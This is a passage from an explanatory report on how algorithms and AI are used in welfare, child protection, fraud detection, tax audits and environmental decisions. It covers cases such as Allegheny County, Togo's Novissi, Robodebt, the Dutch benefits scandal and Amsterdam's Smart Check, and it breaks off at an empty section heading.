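Many critics see these tools as a way of watching the poor. A parent who gets therapy from a public clinic leaves a record that the county can use, while one who pays a private therapist does not. Nine of the 13 workers and supervisors whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said that the Allegheny tool scored families with a lot of contact with public services too high and those with little contact too low.

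The county replied that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. It also stopped using benefit records in the version it introduced in November 2018. But a model can still reflect poverty through records of arrests or public health care, which, as one supervisor pointed out, may be correlated with being on welfare.

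The evidence on how risk scores affect poor families is mixed. In Colorado, the score reduced harm to children from low-income families without widening the income gap in investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research by Parker and colleagues on tools used after an agency has decided to investigate. With these tools, investigations of poorer families increased in some counties, while gaps narrowed in others.

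Disability raises a similar problem. The first version of the Allegheny tool used records of public mental health care, so a parent's decision to seek treatment could affect the score. The Colorado model left disability out but relied heavily on past reports. If neighbours or doctors are quicker to report parents with disabilities, its scores can still reflect this. Grimon and Mills compared results by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but not by whether parents had a disability.

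Another objection is that the models predict removal instead of harm. Removal is a decision by officials and courts, who may have treated some families unfairly. If two groups of children are in equal danger, but courts have removed 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, a model that predicts removal accurately will give the first group higher scores, and workers may conclude that those children are in more danger. The scores can also create a feedback loop. In Northampton County the score led to more placements, so a model trained on them would partly learn from the effects of its own advice.

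In the model's favour, Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores later came to more harm, according to hospital records that the developers had not used. This was true across the main racial, ethnic, gender and income groups they examined. Removal is therefore a useful but imperfect indicator of danger. Agencies must also choose what to predict when they use scores to look for welfare fraud.

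Public concern has stopped some of these projects. Oregon dropped its tool after critics warned that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for similar reasons. Some critics fear that governments will eventually save money by letting such tools make decisions alone, although Allegheny County says it never uses its tool that way.

### Harm that the data do not show

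Hospital records are a better measure of harm than an agency's own decisions, but they miss emotional abuse, neglect that never leads to a hospital visit, and injuries that parents hide. They also include ordinary accidents. In the Colorado trial, visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change.

New reports to the agency depend on who notices a problem and chooses to report it. One Allegheny caseworker, reviewing the case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, believed the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Other caseworkers thought people were too quick to report Black families. A score that helps officials choose among referrals cannot correct unequal reporting. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children face the same dangers, but people report 200 children from the first group and 100 from the second. If the agency investigates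 40 percent of each group's referrals, it will investigate 80 from the first group and 40 from the second.

Removals are even harder to interpret. In the Allegheny study, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted an investigation as a false alarm if it did not lead to foster care within six months, even if the family got useful help. They treated every removal as a sign of real danger, including any that the court had ordered by mistake. They found a larger fall in false alarms when they used whether investigators confirmed an allegation instead, but that measure still relies on the agency's own judgement.

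None of these measures shows how parents and children experience an investigation, or whether they consider the process fair. In Colorado, many families whose cases the team closes never learn that anyone reported them, so they have no chance to correct the records used to calculate their score before someone reports them again.

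## Algorithms that decide who gets aid and who is investigated

A government that wants to give cash to its poorest citizens may not know who they are. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, faced this problem in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. Its last census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. The government launched Novissi, which paid people roughly $10 every two weeks through their phones. At first, the government chose recipients around the capital by the occupation they had given when they registered to vote.

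Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped extend Novissi to the rural poor:

1. The government picked the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, using estimates of wealth based on satellite images.
2. Interviewers phoned people in these areas and asked about their possessions and living conditions. The researchers turned the answers of 8,915 people into poverty scores.
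3. They matched these scores to phone company records of how each person used their phone, and trained a model to predict the scores from the records.
4. The model estimated the poverty of other phone users in these cantons. People registered by phone, and the programme paid those whom the model ranked poorest.

### Whom Novissi missed

The rural budget covered 29 percent of the people in the chosen cantons. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, the poorest 290 count as poor, and there is money for 290 payments. If 136 payments reach poor people, the other 154 go to better-off people, and 154 poor people get nothing. The exclusion error, the share of poor people who get nothing, is 154/290, or 53 percent. The inclusion error, the share of payments that go to people who aren't poor, is also 53 percent. The two are equal whenever there are as many payments as poor people, because each misdirected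 payment leaves one poor person out. If the budget doubled and 210 of the 580 payments reached poor people, the exclusion error would fall to 28 percent, but the inclusion error would rise to 64 percent.

The phone model's exclusion error in rural Togo was in fact 53 percent. Aiken and colleagues compared it with other methods, and also simulated a nationwide programme for the poorest 29 percent:

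| How the programme chooses people | Exclusion error, rural | Exclusion error, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures, which are larger districts | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Formula based on a survey of every household | Not tested | 37% |

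Compared with geographic targeting, the phone model reduced exclusion errors from 67 to 53 percent in the rural programme (a 21 percent reduction) and from 52 to 50 percent nationwide (a 4 percent reduction). Location predicts wealth well across the whole country but much less well within its 100 poorest cantons, where phone records can help distinguish poorer people from their richer neighbours. Nationwide, paying farm workers would have done slightly better than the phone model.

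Togo had no social registry, a database of every household's circumstances. With one, a nationwide programme could have ranked households by their possessions, with an exclusion error of 46 percent, or used the formula in the table, with an exclusion error of 37 percent. The phone model's exclusion error was 9 to 35 percent higher than those of these two methods. Surveys measure living conditions directly, while phone use is only loosely related to them. But the 37 percent figure assumes recent, complete data, and building a registry during the pandemic was impractical.

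The rural comparison may also make the phone model look better than it is. The researchers could not measure what people spent, so they judged every method against the survey-based poverty score, which captures only about half of the variation in spending. Only the phone model had been trained to predict that score.

An error of about 50 percent is within the usual range for poverty targeting, which is hard by any method. Aiken (2024), in *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, notes that household surveys and community rankings typically miss 35 to 55 percent of the people they aim to reach when a programme targets the poorest fifth of a country. Her studies in Togo, Afghanistan and Bangladesh found that digital data identified poor households better than simple rules based on place or occupation, but usually less well than traditional surveys.

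A government could avoid choosing recipients by paying everyone. Novissi's rural budget of $4 million would have given each of its 154,238 registrants about $26, or about $89 each if it paid only 29 percent of them. Aiken and colleagues calculated that even imperfect targeting did more good than equal payments for all, assuming an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person. Their calculation does not include how people feel when they get nothing and a neighbour who is no poorer gets $89.

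### Fairness among people with phones

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the model wrongly excluded some groups more than others. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or for any ethnic group, religion or age group, although accuracy varied slightly. Geographic targeting produced the largest imbalances between groups.

However, the model could score only people with a record of phone use. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 percent of women. The gap between men and women was smaller for access than for ownership, because 77 percent of rural households had at least one phone and several people could register through the same phone with separate SIM cards. Still, a programme can reach fewer women even if its model treats male and female phone users equally.

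Most eligible people never registered, so the model never assessed them. Only about 40 percent tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these obstacles were independent of the model's errors, a programme that correctly identified 47 percent of the poor would pay only about 14 percent of them. The obstacles overlap in practice, so the true figure may differ. Still, help with registration might have reached more poor people than a better model.

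The model also becomes less accurate as it ages. When the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of payments that reached the poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, which cancelled most of the gain over geographic targeting. People who learn that heavy phone use counts against them could change how they use their phones. Both problems would be worse in a permanent programme than in a one-off emergency payment.

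### Robodebt and the wrong calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who did not owe it. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared old welfare payments with tax records to find people who had been overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records showed only annual income, so the scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops working to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200 that she earns in a fortnight. She earns nothing while she studies, so she is entitled to the full amount. But her income averaged over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$100. Using this average gives her a debt of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or A$5,200, although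 she reported everything correctly.

Cases like this were common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, wrote in an article republished by Austaxpolicy that only about 5 percent of people who had earnings while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year, and below 3 percent of those on youth payments did. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

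The royal commission into Robodebt called the program "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt did not use machine learning. The program worked as designed, but its rule of averaging income gave wrong results and broke the law on how to calculate income, so a better prediction model would not have fixed the problem.

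Officials were at fault for keeping the Robodebt scheme going. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The commission found that there was dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and that public servants went to great lengths to deliver the savings ministers wanted. The ombudsman and other watchdogs failed to stop it. Automation made these failures worse by reducing human checks and letting one mistake reach hundreds of thousands of people.

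The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 of them. The scheme was meant to save money, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the debts it claimed. The article also reports that some victims went without food and others died by suicide.

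The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government said it would consider a legal framework and an auditing agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Publishing Robodebt's rules and algorithms would probably have exposed its arithmetic mistake quickly, because anyone who knew the benefit rules could have spotted it.

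### The Dutch benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. From 2013 to 2019, the authority used a machine-learning model trained on past applications to score new claims and changes to existing ones every month. Officials checked those with the highest scores, and the model never decided a claim itself.

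The model was discriminatory. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful. A later analysis found that another indicator, based on how long someone had held a Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

But the law and its enforcement caused much of the harm. For years the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a few hundred euros of their own childcare payments might have to repay the full €10,000. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the law had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also blamed ministers for budget pressures that rewarded finding fraud, and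 judges for failing to protect people. An unbiased model would have spread these penalties more evenly, but they would still have been unfair.

According to a government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected nearly 93,000 applications for rent and childcare benefits from more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were also officially recognised victims of the scandal. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as frauds, and other counts are higher. The model's selections can therefore directly account for only about a fifth of the victims. Officials found others in different ways. For example, the tax office admitted singling out about 11,000 families as dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

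The government study also compared how officials treated people in checks that used the model and checks that did not. In a sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 221 people did not fully answer a request for information, and officials sent reminders to 71 of them. In similar checks that did not use the model, 197 people did not fully answer, and 14 got a reminder. When officials sent no reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. The study found no sign that officials treated people selected by the model more harshly, but it did not examine whether the model had selected them correctly.

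The model's apparent success is hard to interpret. Officials reduced or stopped benefits in 60 to 70 percent of the cases it selected, but some of those recipients may only have failed to answer a letter. A model trained on such outcomes partly predicts who has trouble with paperwork.

The scandal also shows that leaving the final decision to a person is not enough. Officials decided every case the model selected, but they were applying a harsh law. The child protection workers who overruled their scores had more freedom to use their judgement.

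### SyRI and the secret model

The Dutch government had another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the law did not make the system transparent enough for anyone to check.

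It is unclear whether SyRI used machine learning. The government denied that the system learned from data, but it kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check this or determine whether the model was accurate or biased. The court did find fault with the law, which allowed the government to combine large amounts of personal data without adequate safeguards. Administrators made this worse by not telling people that the system had flagged them. Such secrecy is one of Danaher's objections to rule by algorithm, and here it was enough for the court to rule against the system without proof that its results were wrong.

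### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these failures when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

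The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its design let people see how each item affected the score. Investigators still had to check every flagged application. They could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes, so a false alarm could be stressful and delay a payment.

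The designers then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model with the city's cooperation and published these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
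| Share of applicants with no problem whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

Equalising one measure can make another less equal. Suppose 50 percent of applications in one group and 25 percent in another contain serious errors. In each group, the model wrongly flags 10 percent of all applicants and catches 60 percent of the errors. It correctly flags 30 percent of applicants in the first group, so a quarter of its flags there are wrong. In the second, it correctly flags 15 percent, so 40 percent of its flags are wrong. To equalise the share of wrong flags without changing the number of false alarms,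 the city would have to catch only 30 percent of the errors in the first group.

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among those who had not needed investigation. In tests on earlier applications, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, and nobody at the city had checked for bias against them.

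When the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a real problem barely changed. The city ended the project in November 2023. It estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

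The likely reason for the excess investigations is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to give everyone too high a score. The city could have corrected this by raising the cut-off.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have fitted past applicants too closely, or the new applicants may have differed from them. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women. Women would then be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

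The pilot showed that a correction can work on old cases and fail on new ones. It did not show that a fair model is impossible, since the city tested only one correction and stopped when the results were bad. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model.

Others thought better technology would not solve the problem. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the designers to drop age and some other variables, but it still opposed the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, which weakened the project's legitimacy regardless of its error rates.

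After ending the project, the city returned to relying on its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Rotterdam also suspended a welfare-fraud model, which Lighthouse Reports found was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. In France, campaigners have gone to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes.

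### Choosing what to predict

Changing what a model predicts can shift the burden much more than reweighting does. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines the best-known case, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it.

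At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illnesses instead, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14 to 27 percent. They also worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. A federal rule issued in 2024 required American health care providers and insurers to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools by May 2025.

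Tax agencies face a similar choice. Suppose an agency has time for one more audit. One taxpayer has an 80 percent chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 30 percent chance of owing an extra $20,000. The agency will audit the first taxpayer if its model predicts whether a return contains an error, and the second if its model predicts the amount owed, since the second taxpayer's expected debt is $6,000 and the first's is $400.

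Black, Elzayn and colleagues used American tax data in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) to test how the choice of what an algorithm predicts affects who is audited. Predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead of the chance of an error moved audits toward people with high incomes and raised more revenue. Standard methods for making an algorithm fairer reduced some of the differences between income groups but made the algorithm perform much worse. In this case, changing what the algorithm predicted improved both fairness and revenue more than those methods did. However, audits of wealthy people take more work, so an agency that maximises revenue per dollar of audit costs may still prefer to audit the poor.

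What the algorithm was set to look for also affected racial gaps in tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not know anyone's race. Most of the gap was among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The researchers found that focusing on wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black people in this group, while selecting claimants by total unpaid tax would not have. Later in 2023 the agency said it would greatly reduce its audits of this credit and several others.

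A welfare office could also use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who criticised Smart Check, asked why Amsterdam did not build one. A false alarm would then mean an unnecessary letter or phone call instead of an investigation. Such a system would still need personal data, and some people might not want the city to contact them, but its mistakes would do much less harm.

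## AI in decisions on climate, land and nature

Environmental agencies use AI to predict hazards, to rank the places where they could act, and to help people compare plans. An accurate prediction helps only if somebody acts on it, and the action may still fail to save a harvest or clean up a river. Most studies measure only how accurate the predictions are. A few also measure whether decisions changed, but hardly any measure the effect on the environment.

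### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who plant after the first rains can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when lasting rain would begin in their area. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how they produced these forecasts:

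1. From old rain-gauge records, they calculated how likely the rains were to begin in each of the coming weeks, given that they had not begun yet.
2. They took rainfall forecasts from two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European weather centre.
3. A statistical model combined the two sources. It could trust the AI models more for the coming week and the old records more for later weeks.
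4. The ministry sent farmers the resulting probabilities, in wording based partly on focus groups.

The first step makes the test of the AI much harder. In one region, the old records give a 9 percent chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June. If they have not begun by that date, the chance is 42 percent, and a farmer can see that the fields are dry. Forecasters often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 42 percent, a forecast of 9 percent gets an average penalty of 0.35, and a forecast of 42 percent gets 0.24. A model could therefore score 31 percent better than the usual baseline just by using the fact that the rains have not begun.

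The combined forecast was about 15 percent better than the harder baseline one week ahead for the years 2000 to 2024, and slightly better four weeks ahead. Google's model on its own gave overconfident forecasts and did worse than the old records. In 2025, when the monsoon paused on its way north, the combined forecast beat the usual, easier baseline by about 20 percent.

Farmers received probabilities because the same forecast can justify different choices for different farmers. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a dry spell, and planting now earns an extra 3,000 rupees if the rains last but loses 6,000 if they don't. Planting now then gains 300 rupees on average. A farmer with irrigation, who would lose only 1,000 in a dry spell, gains 1,800 on average. But a farmer who would have to borrow to replant, and would lose 12,000 in total, loses 1,500 on average and should wait.

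It is less clear how much the forecasts improved farmers' decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether farmers change their plans, not whether they earn more that season. One season's profits depend heavily on luck, and a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a smaller average harvest in return for less risk. However, this test works only if farmers understand the forecast, because misunderstanding it can also lead them to change their plans.

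Farmers seem to respond to forecasts. University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes an earlier study in about 250 villages. Farmers there would hear that the monsoon had reached India's southern tip, then often wait until it reached them, when it can be too late to change crops or plant more land. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in an earlier rollout to 9.45 million farmers, 90 percent of those surveyed found the forecasts useful for planting decisions. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, cites a World Bank report that forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560. That figure is a maximum, and the average may be far lower.

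Forecasts cost so little per farmer that a small average benefit might justify them. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to reach 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents each. If one farmer in a hundred gained $60, the benefits would match the cost.

Farmers who cannot act on a forecast gain least from it. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, point to weak local advice and limited irrigation as threats to smallholders' crops in 2026. Farmers without savings also suffer more when a forecast is wrong. In May 2026, India's weather service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early, but Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*, reports that it came late. Some aid programmes send cash when a flood forecast passes a set threshold, so that poor families can prepare. A false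 alarm does less harm under these programmes because families still have the money.

### Inspections of hazardous waste sites

There is better evidence that AI can improve an agency's choice of sites to inspect. The E&E Lab at the University of Chicago used nearly two decades of records from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to predict which sites would break hazardous waste rules. The model did better than the EPA on past data, but regulators were not convinced.

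According to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment*, the data covered only about 2 percent of sites. Inspectors had not picked those sites at random, so nobody knew whether the predictions would hold for the rest. The researchers and the EPA therefore ran a national field test, in which inspectors visited some sites chosen by the model and others chosen by the agency. The model raised the share of inspections that found a severe violation by 79 percent, compared with the 46 percent the researchers had expected. (The lab's own summary gives 82 percent.) At that rate, if inspectors found severe violations at 20 of every 100 sites the agency chose, they would find them at about 36 of every 100 the model chose. The EPA then adopted the model nationwide.

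Neither account reports whether less waste leaked into soil or water. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* proposes a trial that would come closer to answering that. Air-pollution inspectors would get access to a similar model in stages, and researchers would check whether the inspectors use it and measure environmental outcomes, partly by satellite.

Better oversight can reduce pollution even without AI. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, found that such a programme reduced discharges while reported violations rose. Agencies therefore cannot use the number of violations they find to measure pollution.

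A model also cannot make up for inspections that never happen. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661 of them. The other 1,328 were not inspected in that period. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reports that every kind of EPA inspection it examined became less frequent in 2025. If an agency used a model to find 79 percent more violations per inspection, it would lose that entire gain by cutting inspections by 44 percent.

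### Pollution that the law allows

Manure spread on frozen fields can wash into rivers. Wisconsin generally bans large livestock farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March, and from spreading solid manure on snow or frozen ground. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model to spot manure in satellite images and tested it with the state regulator in early 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, 2025).

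The model reduced 40,995 images to 533 alerts. Staff dismissed most of these at their desks, followed up 123, and confirmed manure in 64 cases. Only 11 of the 64 were clear violations. In 27 cases the farmers had reportedly spread the manure before 1 February, and most of the others involved farms too small for the ban to apply.

Complaints normally reveal only one or two violations a year, so 11 was a large increase. The regulator still doubted that the tool was worth the work unless it could distinguish legal from illegal spreading. An environmental group that tested the same model was more enthusiastic, because it also wanted to document harmful spreading that the law allows. The model was about equally accurate for both organisations. Its most valuable result may be evidence of a large gap in the law, which the legislature would have to close. Rothbacher and colleagues did not measure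 whether any river became cleaner.

The work of checking alerts can also weaken enforcement. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a regulator who invests only partly in AI monitoring may end up with a backlog instead of deterring polluters. False alarms then matter as much as the number of violations detected.

### Counting violators or counting pollution

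Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA set itself the goal of halving the share of facilities in serious violation. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, simulated two ways to choose facilities. One ranked them by their chance of a serious violation, which fits the EPA's goal, and the other by how far they were likely to exceed their pollution limits. The two lists had only about half of their facilities in common:

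| | Ranked by chance of violation | Ranked by amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities found to be in serious violation | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess over limits (weighted index) | 116 | 210 |
| Minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |

Ranking by amount finds fewer violators but much more pollution, and moves some attention to denser areas where more minority residents live. The difference in minority share is small, though statistically significant.

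The EPA could also meet its official goal of halving the number of violators with very little effect on pollution. Among facilities with their own permits that seriously violated the rules and reported nitrogen, the milder half accounted for only 1.8 percent of the total excess. Bringing that half into compliance would leave about 98 percent of the excess in place. Benami and colleagues measured excess as a percentage of each facility's limit, so the share in tonnes may differ. As with tax audits, the choice of what to predict affects both the results and who benefits.

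Agencies that rely on complaints instead of facility records face unequal reporting, as child protection agencies do. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) cites national data from China in which the number of complaints varied with income and internet access.

### Choosing land to restore

CAPTAIN is a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose land for protection or restoration. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, applied it to South America's Atlantic Forest, using data on more than 3,800 species of trees and shrubs. It works like this:

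1. The researchers divide the region into about 16,000 squares and estimate each one's species, carbon, damage and restoration cost.
2. A small neural network turns 16 facts about each square, such as its cost and its number of threatened species, into a score.
3. The program restores the 160 squares with the highest scores, and a simulation works out how plants grow and spread.
4. The network scores the squares again. After 30 rounds, the program has restored 4,800 squares, about 30 percent of the region.
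5. Training adjusts the network toward choices that earn a higher reward.

The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = a × carbon gained + b × species protected + c × money saved

Silvestro and colleagues kept c at 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 between carbon and species:

| | Carbon only | Carbon and species equally | Species only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares shared with the carbon-only plan | 100% | 63% | 34.5% |
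| Carbon gained, tonnes per hectare | 69–70 | 54–59 | 30–37 |
| Species left without any protection | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |

Giving species equal weight moves more than a third of the sites. It reduces the carbon total by about a fifth but leaves far fewer species unprotected.

Because the weight on money never changed, these results do not show what adding a cost term does. A small invented example does. A planner can restore two of four sites and gives each a score out of 1 for carbon, species, cost, and harm to poor farmers who would lose land:

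| Site | Carbon | Species | Cost | Harm | Carbon + species | Minus cost | Minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The planner picks sites A and C when only carbon and species count. Subtracting the cost changes the choice to B and D, the cheap sites where poor farmers live. Subtracting the harm to farmers as well changes it back to A and C.

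The same thing could happen in the Atlantic Forest. Silvestro and colleagues estimated costs from travel time, elevation and crop value. Land where a poor family grows a little food has a low crop value, so it looks cheap to restore, and the reward doesn't include the family's loss. The researchers say that final decisions must also consider the interests of Indigenous and local communities.

All of these gains are simulated. The researchers chose some values at random, such as each species' growth rate, and assumed that restoring a square removes the damage immediately. The simulation also moves a species to a lower risk category when it occupies enough restored land, so part of the improvement follows from how the simulation defines risk. Some of the researchers work for Captain Technologies, so an independent test would be useful.

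Poorly documented species benefit least. The researchers had to leave out 212 species with fewer than three records, some of which may be rare and especially need protection. When they filled gaps in the data in different ways, 94 percent of the chosen squares in the carbon plan stayed the same, compared with 74 percent in the species plan.

In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) used CAPTAIN to choose protected areas in the seas around New Zealand. In the simulation, protection reduced the number of critically endangered species from 60 to 5 or 6. Ten patterns of disturbance, meant to represent events such as marine heatwaves, produced identical results. The disturbances were apparently too mild to matter, so the test cannot show whether the plan would work under a severe one. The researchers also note that whether any area became protected would depend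 on legal and political steps, which the model leaves out.

### Comparing plans with the people affected

A ranking requires someone to choose the weights in advance. Planning tools can instead show people several options and let them argue about the weights. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes a project at Utrecht University in which people with a stake in Dutch flood policy compare AI-generated strategies that balance the needs of farming, cities and shipping. Another tool, ClimateIQ, combines physical models with neural networks to project climate risks within cities, and communities can use these projections to plan.

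One plan might flood farmland to protect a city, while another raises the dykes at twice the price. Ranking the plans by a single score would hide the conflict between farmers and taxpayers, while a good planning tool would show both groups what they would lose under each plan. The software would still determine which options people consider, because it generates the list.

The centre reports no measured results for either tool, so it is unclear whether they lead to better decisions or less flood damage. It does report that participants who used a different tool, for urban planning, felt more confident in decisions made with AI. Their confidence is weak evidence that the decisions were better, since people in the charity experiment preferred discussions with an AI facilitator that shifted money away from one charity. In a better test, researchers would randomly give some groups the planning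 tool and others printed maps, then ask independent engineers to judge the plans and residents who had not taken part whether they accept them.

### AI's own electricity and water

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double to about 945 by 2030. It put their water use at roughly 560 billion litres a year, including water used to generate their electricity. These figures cover everything data centres do, not only AI. A global total is also a poor measure of the effect on water supplies, because a litre matters much more in a dry region.

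The environmental tools described here probably account for very little of this. Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained each of their main models in 19 to 58 hours on one machine, and AI weather models need a fraction of the computing power of traditional ones. A country could have monsoon forecasts and restoration plans without most of the data centres companies are now building.

### Do the savings outweigh the emissions?

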